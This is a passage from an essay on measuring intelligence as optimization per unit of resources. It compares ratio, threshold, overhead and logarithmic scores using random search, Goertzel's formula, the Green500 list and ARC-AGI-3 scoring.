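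On a single problem, three random searchers that pool their results are equivalent to one searcher making 3,000 draws. Their best result reaches 12.4 bits, about 1.6 more than one searcher achieves alone. The gain is close to log₂ 3 for any large search, so tripling a million draws also adds about 1.6 bits. To reach 32.4 bits on the single problem, the searchers would need about 3.2 billion draws in total, which would take about 3.2 million searchers instead of three.

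The copies' bits of optimization add up when the problem can be split. For example, if a design has three independent parts that the copies can judge separately, each copy can search for one part. But the copies must search for a single outcome together if only the finished design is rated.

The reader's claim comes closest to holding on a single problem when success is rare and partial success counts for nothing. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 forum post, points out in its comments that even a 1% or 5% chance of solving a hard problem can be valuable, because enough retries or enough equally able researchers will eventually solve it. With a 5% chance per attempt, three independent attempts succeed 14.3% of the time, nearly triple the rate for one attempt. The gain shrinks as the chance of success grows, so with a 50% chance per attempt, three attempts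 succeed 87.5% of the time, less than double the rate for one. The comments add that people find it hard to avoid repeating their own mistakes, so real attempts may be less independent than this calculation assumes.

### How learning algorithms scale

Measurements of language models support the forum's other reply, that AI algorithms typically gain less than proportionally from extra resources. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* examines well-known graphs of a model's test loss, a measure of its inaccuracy, against the computation, data and parameters used to build it. The graphs show power laws with small negative exponents, which look like steady declines toward very low loss because both axes are logarithmic. If the exponent is −0.05, for example, tripling the computation reduces the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

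A small reduction in loss might let a model do something much more useful, so loss isn't a direct measure of optimization power. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* looks at test performance instead. It argues that each tenfold increase in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, adds a roughly constant amount of ability. The author guesses about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Random search has the same kind of curve, since ten times as many draws add about 3.3 bits, but this doesn't mean that models search at random.

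A commenter objected that the shape of these curves may come from the tests, because nobody publishes a test that models already pass, and a fixed test leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. The author replied that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description because the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide on it. That is a reason to use the scale to describe test results, but it doesn't address the point about fixed tests. The estimate in IQ points is also rough, as the author says.

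The post also reports that the chance of success on a single task follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. Most tests go from below 10% to above 90% as compute grows by a factor of between about 3 and 100, typically 10. The curve need not be S-shaped on an ordinary axis, and the ratio score divides by ordinary units.

Suppose that success is worth a fixed number of bits and failure is worth nothing. If raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes 10 times as much compute, as is typical, the curve still bends upward at first on a linear compute axis, and the average return peaks at a success rate of about 48%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 57% as high as one at the peak. If the same increase takes more than 81 times as much compute, returns diminish from the start, and the ratio score favors the smallest model, however rarely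 it succeeds.

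## Goertzel's formal measure and the agent that does almost nothing

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a formal measure of intelligence that divides by resources and covers many goals and environments. He introduced this measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) and restated the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). It uses rewards where Yudkowsky's measure uses bits, but it has the same weakness of favoring systems that do very little.

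### The formula term by term

Goertzel started from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into an equation. At each step, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The total reward can't exceed 1. Legg and Hutter multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight, then add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Simple environments get more weight, because each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight.

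Goertzel separated goals from environments, left the weights open and added resources:

Score = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V ÷ Q

The sum runs over every combination of environment, goal, time period and resource use.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ν(μ) | The weight of environment μ |
| γ(g, μ) | The weight of goal g in that environment |
| τ(T) | 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period as long as T, otherwise 0 |
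| V | The agent's expected total reward for that goal, environment and period |
| Q | The resources spent, with memory, time and energy combined into one positive number |
| η(Q) | The probability that the agent spends exactly Q |

If an agent always uses the same amount of resources, Q, on a given task, the task adds its weight times V/Q to the score. This is the ratio score again, with the reward V as the output.

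### Rewards for doing nothing

Suppose there is only one task. An idle agent collects a reward of 0.1 using 0.001 units of resources, so it scores 100. Another agent completes the task and collects the maximum reward of 1 using 1 unit, so it scores 1. To match the idle agent's score, it would have to complete the task with a hundredth of the resources.

If the idle agent still collects 0.1 while using only a millionth of a unit, it scores 100,000, and its score grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges, which rules out infinite scores but still allows enormous ones. Counting resources in whole operations would set a minimum for Q, but it wouldn't change the ranking, because an idle agent using one operation would still score a hundred times higher than its competitor using a thousand.

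An idle agent can get a reward in some of the environments Legg and Hutter describe. In one, the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. In another, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down on the next turn and gets 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. All the rewards halve with every turn. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3. Legg and Hutter use the game to show why an agent needs to look ahead. Once the rewards are divided by resources, however, resting scores higher if it uses less than 3/16 of the resources that climbing does.

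A better choice of environments might remove these free rewards. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) propose leaving out environments where the agent's actions stop affecting its reward. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require that the average reward of an agent acting at random be zero.

Unfortunately, an agent can do better than random using almost no resources. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball sit in two of three cells, and a robot presses a button to choose a cell. It gets 1 for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. Random pressing averages zero, as required. But the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. A robot that looks for the white ball averages 1. If looking takes 1 unit of resources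 and always pressing the first button takes 0.001, dividing by resources gives the robot that looks a score of 1 and the robot that never looks a score of 500.

Dividing by resources also favors waste when the average reward is negative. A robot that always presses the second button averages −0.25, which becomes −250 when divided by its resource use of 0.001. It could raise its score to −0.25 by wasting resources until it had used a full unit.

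Goertzel's formula has another loophole, because V is the agent's average reward and doesn't depend on the resources used in a particular run. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before starting. On heads it does the whole job using 1 unit of resources, and on tails it quits after using 0.001 units and gets no reward. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average 1/Q is 500.5, so it scores about 250, while an agent that always does the job scores 1. Dividing each run's reward by that run's resources before averaging would reduce the coin-tosser's score to 0.5, but the idle agent would still score 100.

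### Averaging over many goals

Goertzel's formula covers many goals, but it divides by resources separately for each goal and then averages the results, so a success that uses few resources can outweigh one that uses many. Breadth therefore may not count against trivial systems here, although it does count against the thermostat in the cross-domain reply.

Suppose two goals have equal weight, one easy and one hard, and each gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A specialist achieves only the easy goal and uses 1 unit of resources. A generalist achieves both, using 2 units on the easy goal and 1,000,000 on the hard one.

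Specialist: ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Generalist: ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 1/1,000,000 = 0.2500005

The generalist gets almost nothing for the hard goal, and because it is slightly less efficient on the easy goal, it scores half as much there as the specialist. To tie under the current weights, it would have to achieve the hard goal using 2 units of resources. For the two to tie without that improvement, the hard goal would need about 99.9998% of the total weight.

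Weights based on simplicity have the opposite effect. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that under Legg and Hutter's weighting, the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Goertzel's formula allows other weights, but keeping these favors easy tasks twice, through the weights and through the division by resources.

Dividing total reward by total resources favors the specialist much more. If the specialist doesn't attempt the hard goal, it gets 1/1 = 1, while the generalist gets 2/1,000,002, or about 0.000002. The specialist's lead grows from a factor of 2 to about 500,000 because the million units now reduce the generalist's credit for both goals, rather than only for the hard goal as in Goertzel's version.

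Pooling does have one advantage, in that it penalizes failure. In Goertzel's version, the specialist could waste a billion units on the hard goal without lowering its score, because zero divided by a billion is still zero. With pooled totals, wasting 500,000 units would reduce its score to the generalist's. Pooling also lowers the coin-tosser's score from 250 to just under 1. The idle agent's score stays at 100 because it has only one task, so there is nothing to pool.

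### Keeping resources separate

Goertzel himself suggests instead treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives, alongside the agent's other goals. An agent is then Pareto-optimal if no other agent dominates it.

This removes the idle agent's hundredfold lead. The agent that does the whole job gets more reward, but the idle agent uses fewer resources, so neither dominates. The specialist and the generalist are unranked for the same reason. But the method can't rank the capable agents first either, and an agent that uses almost no resources is very hard to dominate, because only an agent that uses no more can do so. This is essentially the partial ordering that Yudkowsky fell back on. Splitting resources into several kinds leaves even more pairs unranked, because an agent that uses less memory than another can't be dominated by it, even if it is slower and gets less reward.

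A penalty for resource use would keep a single score. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence mainly by how efficiently a system uses prior knowledge and experience, suggests that computation, time and energy could be included as "a regularization term", which in machine learning usually means an added penalty for something undesirable. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of resources used. If that amount is 0.5, the agent that does the whole job scores 0.5 and the idle agent scores just under 0.1. Using fewer resources can't raise the idle agent's score above 0.1, so it no longer grows without limit.

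The difficulty is setting the penalty per unit of resources. At 0.5 per unit, the penalty for the generalist's million units far exceeds its reward. The generalist beats the specialist only if the penalty is below about one millionth per unit, and at that rate the other two agents lose almost nothing for the resources they use.

### Should resources be in the definition at all?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, perhaps because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

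They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human, and argue that nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This objection to the ratio is stronger than it first appears, because any score that penalizes resource use must rank the rat higher for achieving as much with fewer resources. Muehlhauser had the opposite intuition about almost the same case. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence", since one can admire the rat's brain as a piece of engineering and still think that the rat and the human are equally intelligent.

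Legg and Hutter accept the consequences of ignoring resources, and write that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. The highest possible score on their measure belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future before it acts. AIXI can't be built. AIXItl, a version that could in principle run on a computer, searches through all programs up to a certain length and running time at every step, which takes far too much computation to be practical. Ignoring resources therefore keeps the idle agent from scoring highest, but gives the top score to exhaustive search.

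Even so, Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. If this is meant literally as a quotient, it again favors trivially small systems. They note that an agent acting at random still collects some reward, because some environments reward any action, and choosing random actions takes hardly any computation.

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, takes the opposite view in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" is a much stronger condition than "limited". Every computer has limited memory and speed, but most programs only attempt tasks for which they have enough of both. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, it usually gives the user nothing after two. Wang requires an intelligent system to cope with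 new goals that can arrive at any moment, each with its own deadline.

Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that AIXI ignores the resource limits that make intelligence necessary. He argues that systems with limited resources work fundamentally differently from systems with unlimited resources, and don't necessarily come to resemble them as their resources grow. If he is right, closeness to AIXI is a poor standard for judging real agents.

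Wang's definition excludes trivial systems without any arithmetic. A thermostat has all the knowledge and resources it needs for its one job, so it isn't intelligent, however high its ratio score. An exhaustive search that has time to finish fails for the same reason. Random search is a harder case because it can stop after any draw and return the best candidate so far, but it learns nothing from earlier draws, so it doesn't adapt. The definition only determines whether a system qualifies, so it can't rank a mouse against a human if both do.

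### Time limits inside the task

A test can also account for resource use by making the reward depend on finishing in time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that IQ tests usually do this by giving everyone the same fixed time to answer the questions. An agent that takes too long gets fewer rewards, so there is no need to divide its score by the resources it used.

If the costs in the earlier examples are units of time and each goal has its own deadline, the average rewards are:

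| Time limit per goal | Idle agent | Agent that does the whole job | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Finishing early earns no bonus, so the idle agent never scores more than 0.1. It scores higher than the other agent only when the time limit is too short for that agent to finish the task. The generalist scores lower than the specialist at a time limit of 1, ties at 2 and scores higher when there is enough time to achieve the hard goal.

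A measure of efficiency has to count the time an agent spends thinking. In Legg and Hutter's setup the environment waits for each action, so an agent could think for a year between moves without lowering its score. Goertzel's τ selects suitable periods, but it measures them in the same kind of turns, so he needs Q to account for computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle unfamiliar interactive environments, uses the number of actions an agent needs as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. This penalizes blindly trying moves in the environment, but a system that simulates a million moves internally before making one uses only one action.

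The result still depends on the length of the test. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn about 0.9 per turn with one that averages 0.2 for 80 turns while it explores, then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns, the quick starter leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads after that.

Some psychologists would object to including speed in the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that psychometricians usually separate speed tests from tests of potential and put intelligence tests in the second group, reasoning that a dull person would fail many hard problems even with unlimited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that this is probably true but doubt that time and intelligence are independent. A system that finds a reasonable action quickly and improves it when given longer seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for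 a long time. Ignoring time would also make intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search might be good enough.

A time limit alone doesn't stop brute force if the searcher can buy faster hardware. A random searcher that makes a thousand draws before the deadline averages 10.8 bits, but on a computer a thousand times faster it averages 20.8. So the test has to fix the hardware or the energy as well as the time. Every agent then has the same resources, and the score can be the reward itself.

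## Minimum thresholds and fixed overheads in working efficiency rankings

The most direct way to keep trivial systems off the top of a ranking is to set a fixed minimum threshold for optimization power. Systems below the threshold get no score, and the rest are ranked by the ratio score. Yudkowsky's requirement that nothing should score very high if it couldn't build a wooden wagon is already a rough threshold.

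A threshold of ten bits works well for several of the earlier examples. It excludes the single random guess, which averages 1.44 bits, and the thermostat, if its hour counts as 6.6 bits. It admits both natural selection and the imaginary engineers, and dividing by resources then ranks the engineers far higher. It does not exclude the program that prints identical bits, which can exceed any threshold.

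### The smallest system over the bar

A minimum threshold still favors systems that barely meet it. When returns diminish from the first unit of resources onward, a system is most efficient at the smallest budget that qualifies. If the threshold is ten bits, for example, a random searcher needs 575 draws to reach it on average. It then scores 0.017 bits per draw, about 840 times as much as a searcher that makes a million draws.

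| Bar | Draws made by the highest-scoring random searcher | Its score (bits per draw) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.44 |
| 5 bits | 18 | 0.28 |
| 10 bits | 575 | 0.017 |
| 15 bits | about 18,400 | 0.00082 |
| 20 bits | about 589,000 | 0.000034 |

Raising the minimum by one bit roughly doubles the size of the top-ranked system. With a 10-bit minimum, a searcher with 574 draws averages 9.999 bits and gets no score. One more draw adds only 0.0025 bits but moves it to first place.

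In these figures, the ten-bit minimum applies to average performance. If it applied to single runs instead, lucky guesses would rank first. One blind guess in 1,024 reaches ten bits, and the guesses that do average 11.4 bits from one draw. With a thousand guessers, there is a 62% chance that at least one reaches the minimum and outscores every real search in the table.

With a minimum threshold, the ratio score mostly measures how few resources a system needs to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 10 bits. One system reaches it with 5 units of resources and cannot go further. Another needs 6 units to reach it, but achieves 100 bits with 100 units. The first scores 2 bits per unit. The second scores 1.67 if it stops at 10 bits and 1 if it continues to 100, so it ranks lower either way. Someone who needs exactly 10 bits should choose the first system. But as a ranking of intelligence, the score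 leaves out everything the second system can do above the threshold.

### The Green500

The Green500 list has ranked supercomputers by energy efficiency since 2007. Virginia Tech's *Inaugural Green500 List* (2007) describes the score as a machine's speed on LINPACK, a standard linear algebra test, divided by the electrical power it draws. The usual unit today is gigaflops per watt, or billions of calculations per second for each watt. Since a watt is one joule per second, this is the same as billions of calculations per joule, a ratio score with energy as the resource.

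The list ranks only machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. *GreenGraph500 Submission Rules Version 1.1* (Hoefler, 2014) states the same rule explicitly for a sister ranking for data-intensive computing. An entrant must be at least as fast as the slowest machine on that year's Graph500, the corresponding speed list.

An entry rule alone doesn't stop operators from qualifying a large machine at full size and then running the energy test on a small part of it. In *Power Measurement Tutorial for the Green500 List*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2007) noted that the efficiency ratio can change with the number of nodes, the separate computers in the machine. They therefore required operators to measure power during the run that set the machine's maximum speed. They also conceded that no ideal measure of efficiency exists for supercomputers.

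Judging by the published figures, the list no longer seems to hold every machine to this requirement. In the June 2026 edition (TOP500, 2026), the winner, KAIROS, has a speed of 3.05 petaflops (a petaflop is a million gigaflops) and draws 46 kilowatts. That works out at 66 gigaflops per watt, but its official rating is 73.28. For Capella, in sixth place, the same division gives 54, against a rating of 68. The efficiency ratings probably come from separate runs or measurements. Chips often use less energy per calculation when they run more slowly, so a separate run would let an operator tune the machine for efficiency.

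### Do machines near the cut-off win?

Recent winners have been more scattered across the TOP500 than they would be if the threshold worked on supercomputers as it does on random search. In that case, the winner would usually be near the bottom of the list.

| Edition | Green500 winner | Its place on the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Frontier TDS | 29 |
| November 2022 | Henri | 405 |
| June 2023 | Henri | 255 |
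| November 2023 | Henri | 293 |
| November 2024 | JEDI | 222 |
| June 2025 | JEDI | 259 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS | 420 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS | 446 |

Henri and KAIROS were both in the bottom hundred of the TOP500 when they first won the efficiency ranking. So was an early winner at the University of Warsaw, which ranked 422nd according to ITPro's *IBM dominates the list of top 20 green supercomputers*. JEDI was in the middle of the list when it won, in TOP500 (2024) and TOP500 (2025). Frontier TDS, the winner in the June list from TOP500 (2022), was near the top. Three of these five winners were small, but five machines are too few to establish a tendency.

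In June 2026, the ten most efficient machines had a median TOP500 place of 245, about what ten random picks from the list would give. In the November 2022 edition (TOP500, 2022), their median place was 50, and Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ranked sixth for efficiency. Small machines often top the efficiency ranking, but the most efficient machines don't consistently cluster near the cut-off.

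Newer chips matter more than size. Henri was the first system built with Nvidia's H100 processor, and when KAIROS took the lead, TOP500 (2025) reported that the top three systems all had the same architecture. According to the list's commentary, smaller machines have a slight advantage over larger ones with identical technology. KAIROS, with 13,056 cores, ranks above ROMEO-2025, which has 47,328 cores and an efficiency rating of 70.91. Levante's GPU extension, in third place, is an exception because it is smaller than ROMEO-2025 but slightly less efficient.

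Frontier TDS gives a cleaner comparison because it is essentially one rack of Frontier. In November 2022 it was about 57 times slower than the full machine and 20% more efficient. JUPITER Booster uses the same Nvidia chips and computer platform as KAIROS and runs about 330 times as fast. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives speed and power figures for JUPITER that work out to 63.3 gigaflops per watt. This is 14% below KAIROS's official rating, but only about 4% below the 66 gigaflops per watt calculated from KAIROS's own speed and power.

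When a random searcher goes from 575 draws to 330 times as many, its score falls by a factor of about 180. Supercomputers lose little efficiency as they grow because LINPACK splits well across many processors, so returns barely diminish. The threshold therefore has much less bias toward small systems to offset on the Green500 than it would in a ranking of minds. Henri's efficiency even improved slightly as it grew. TOP500 (2023) recorded that its speed rose from 2.04 to 2.88 petaflops, which moved it up 150 places, while its efficiency went from 65.09 to 65.40 gigaflops per watt.

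There is direct evidence, though, that people build systems with the minimum threshold in mind. In IEEE Spectrum's *Supercomputing's Future Is Green and Interconnected* (2024), Henri's architect, Ian Fisk, recalled that an Nvidia engineer had seen that a machine could make the TOP500 and lead the Green500. Nvidia sold the hardware at an educational discount, partly because "we were aiming for this benchmark". Fisk added that his institute mainly wanted the machine for its scientists.

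### Finishing the level first

The AI test *ARC-AGI-3* uses a different minimum threshold. Each of its game-like environments is a series of levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only after completing it. The score then depends on how many actions the agent used compared with people playing for the first time.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had ten members of the public try each environment. For each level, it sets the human baseline, *h*, to the upper-median number of actions taken by the people who finished. An agent that finishes in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)². Matching the baseline earns 100%, taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The paper argues that without the square, an agent that took twice as many actions would still get half the credit, which would separate near-human play too weakly from much worse play.

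*ARC-AGI-3* also caps the score for each level, so that a lucky shortcut on one level can't outweigh the rest. Its text gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an agent with the official scoring program, gives the formula as the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)², which agrees with the text. An agent therefore reaches the cap by using only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

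The level scores then combine into a weighted average for each environment. With five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15 and the last for 5/15. A second cap limits the environment's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three can't get more than 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average of these scores over all environments.

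Here is how some invented agents would do on five levels with a human baseline of 20 actions each:

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions per completed level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | None | 0% |
| Finds a shortcut on the first level, then stops | 1 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Plays three levels at the human baseline, then stops | 3 | 20 | 40% |
| Finishes everything with twice the actions | 5 | 40 | 25% |
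| Finishes everything at the human baseline | 5 | 20 | 100% |

An agent that does nothing scores zero, because it completes no levels. If the score were levels completed divided by actions, the agent with the shortcut would come first with 0.5 levels per action, ten times the score of the agent that completes every level at the human baseline.

The scoring also removes the incentive to stop early. Each level has its own denominator, and an unfinished level counts as zero no matter how many actions the agent took on it, so trying another level can't lower the score. Efficiency still strongly affects the score. The agent that gives up after three levels outscores the one that finishes all five with twice the actions, even though the last two levels are the hardest.

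Brute force also scores badly, at least when it involves actual moves. The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, when finishing would earn only 4%. It aimed to reject levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Opening levels carry so little weight partly because they are easier, and a random player wins one of the published ones once in 355 attempts.

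Because of the caps, two agents can both score 100% with different numbers of actions, so *VISTA* reports total actions separately. The Foundation leaves the cost of a run out of the formula and plots it on a second axis. This avoids having to decide how many dollars an action is worth, but the score alone can't show whether an agent was cheap to run.

### Adding a fixed overhead

Under a minimum threshold of 10 bits, 9.999 bits and 10 bits count as completely different results. A fixed overhead penalizes small systems more gradually. It adds the same constant c to every system's resources before dividing, so the score is O/(R + c), and a system that uses almost no resources scores only about O/c.

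Radio engineers face a version of this problem when they try to send as many bits as possible per joule. On a standard noisy channel, a transmitter can reliably send at most log₂(1 + P) bits per channel use, where P is the signal's power relative to the noise. With energy measured in the same units, the efficiency is log₂(1 + P)/P.

| Signal power (P) | Bits sent | Bits per unit of signal energy | Bits per unit with an overhead of 1 |
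|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.44 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.72 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

Without an overhead, efficiency is highest as the power approaches zero, where it tends to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits per unit of energy. The best transmitter by this measure therefore sends almost nothing. The information theorist Sergio Verdú developed the general theory in *On Channel Capacity per Unit Cost* in 1990. When one of the available signals has zero cost, as silence does here, the number of bits per unit of cost is highest as the cost approaches zero. As with random search, this is because capacity is a concave function of cost.

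A real transmitter also has to power its circuits. If they draw one unit of power whenever the radio is on, the efficiency becomes log₂(1 + P)/(1 + P). Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(1 + P) = 1, so the most efficient transmit power is P = e − 1, or about 1.72. A transmitter with very low transmit power now scores close to zero, because its circuits still draw a full unit while it sends very little data.

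The size of the overhead determines where the optimum falls. With circuits that draw 0.01 units, the best signal power is about 0.14. With 10 units it is about 7.2, and with 100 units about 37. Random search behaves similarly:

| Overhead added to the draws | Best number of draws | Bits achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 32 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 204 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 91,000 | 17.3 |

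As c grows, differences in R matter less, and the ranking approaches a ranking by O alone, which favors brute force. The size of the fixed overhead therefore determines how far the ranking leans toward trivially small systems or toward brute force. For some comparisons, a wide range of overheads avoids both failures. For example, any overhead from about half a trial to about 10³⁸ trials would rank the imaginary engineers above both the single random guess and natural selection.

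Other rankings depend entirely on the chosen overhead or threshold. In the earlier example, E achieves 10 bits with 10 operations and F achieves 30 bits with 100. E ranks first if the fixed overhead is below 35 operations, F ranks first if it is above 35, and they tie at 35. Similarly, a minimum threshold of 10 bits leaves E first, but a threshold of 11 bits excludes it.

### Who chooses the number?

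The minimum speed for the Green500 is that of the five-hundredth fastest machine. Because nobody chooses this minimum, it is hard to rig for a particular winner, but it changes as other people build computers. Henri fell from 255th to 293rd on the TOP500 in the second half of 2023 with no change in its speed, as the November list from TOP500 (2023) shows. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that KAIROS led the Green500 again in November 2026. By then the slowest machine on the TOP500 ran at 2.857 petaflops, up 7.3% in six months, and KAIROS ran at 3.05. Another rise of the same size would remove KAIROS from both lists and put ROMEO-2025 first on the Green500, although neither machine's efficiency would have changed.

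Limiting the list to the 500 fastest machines makes sense because it is meant for supercomputers, and a slower machine is a doubtful example of one. The number 500 has no special connection with energy. *ARC-AGI-3* has a better reason for its human baseline, since the test is meant to compare AI systems with people. The 115% cap, the square and the level weights are conventions, which the paper defends mostly by describing the distortions they prevent.

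The radio's overhead is the easiest to justify, because an engineer can measure how much power the circuits draw. But someone still has to decide which equipment to include. The 2007 Green500 rules left out storage and front-end nodes, while the rules for data-intensive machines require the power of the whole system, including what it draws when idle. Leaving out shared equipment probably helps small machines, since a large one could spread that equipment's energy use over more calculations.

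Including measured overheads doesn't solve the problem of trivial systems, however, because their overheads are usually tiny. The earlier energy figures for the thermostat's electronics and the person's brain already include the energy each needs just to keep running, and the thermostat still scores about 130 times higher.

The person ranks first only if the overhead is the same for both and larger than about 480 joules, which a brain uses in 24 seconds. But the thermostat doesn't actually use that extra energy, and a meter wouldn't detect it. The only reason to choose a figure above 480 joules is a prior judgment that the person should rank first.

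## Logarithms of resources, tested on two minds

Another remedy for the ratio score is to take the logarithm of resources before comparing them with optimization. Logarithms shrink large numbers, so a trillion operations count as about 40.

Yudkowsky supplied a good test case in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations. Another gets 80 bits from two trillion, on the same kind of task and with the same preferences. The ratio score is the same for both, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per operation. Yudkowsky guessed that the second was better designed, but he offered no formula to distinguish them.

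There are two simple ways to use a logarithm here. The log quotient divides O by log₂ R, and the log difference subtracts log₂ R from O.

| | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|
| O (bits) | 40 | 80 |
| R (operations) | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Ratio score, O/R | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| log₂ R | 39.86 | 40.86 |
| Log quotient | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Log difference | 0.14 | 39.1 |

Both formulas put the second mind ahead, and a comparison with random search shows why that ranking is right. Suppose each operation makes one random draw. A random search of a trillion draws has a 60% chance of reaching 40 bits, and its best draw averages 40.7 bits. The first mind therefore does no better than random search. To find an 80-bit outcome, random search would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ draws on average. The second mind found one with 2 × 10¹² operations, fewer by a factor of about 6 × 10¹¹.

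The ratio doesn't capture this because it is based on the assumption that the second 40 bits are no harder to get than the first 40. That is true of separate problems but not of a single search.

In practice a random draw takes more than one operation, because a program has to generate each candidate and evaluate it. If a draw takes 1,000 operations, the first mind's budget allows a billion draws, worth about 30 bits, so the first mind beats random search by 10 bits after all. The second mind beats random search by 49 bits, so the gap between the two minds is still 39 bits.

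### Why a logarithm suits blind search

Each extra bit doubles the average number of random draws needed, so R draws buy roughly log₂ R bits. Subtracting log₂ R from O leaves the bits that a system achieves beyond what blind search would get for the same price. The formula can also be written as

O − log₂ R = log₂ (2^O ÷ R)

where 2^O is the number of draws that blind search would need on average to do as well.

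Here is how random search itself scores, with one draw as the unit of resource:

| Draws | Expected O (bits) | O/R | Log quotient | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Undefined | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.011 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 0.000021 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

The log difference hardly changes as a random search gets longer, as it should, because a longer random search uses no better method than a short one. A single guess still ranks first among random searches, but only by 0.6 bits, so any system that beats random search by a full bit ranks above it.

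Biologists have a closely related score. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure the intelligence of living things by K, the base-10 logarithm of the resources a blind search would use divided by the resources the organism's own search uses. A K of zero means chance performance, and each increase of 1 means a further tenfold reduction in resources, or 3.32 bits. If one operation allows one draw, the first mind has a K of 0.04 and the second a K of 11.8.

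Chis-Ciure and Levin apply K to amoebas that follow a chemical trail and to flatworms that regrow their heads. They estimate that these organisms search between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than chance. The upper figure is about 70 bits, far above the second mind's 39 bits. But their blind searcher takes a random walk, moving one step at a time through the states open to the organism, while ours draws outcomes independently, so the two figures don't show that a flatworm is the better optimizer. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and that an unfairly handicapped blind searcher makes any organism look intelligent.

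### How AI performance grows with compute

Random search has logarithmic returns as a matter of arithmetic, but whether better searchers do too is an empirical question. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If O were a constant times log₂ R, the log quotient would equal that constant for every model, large or small. It would then measure the quality of a design independently of its size, which is probably the best argument for the log quotient.

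The published charts for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, fit this description. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rises in roughly a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The paper argues that many people who were excited by such charts had misread them, because the straight line hides the exponential growth in compute.

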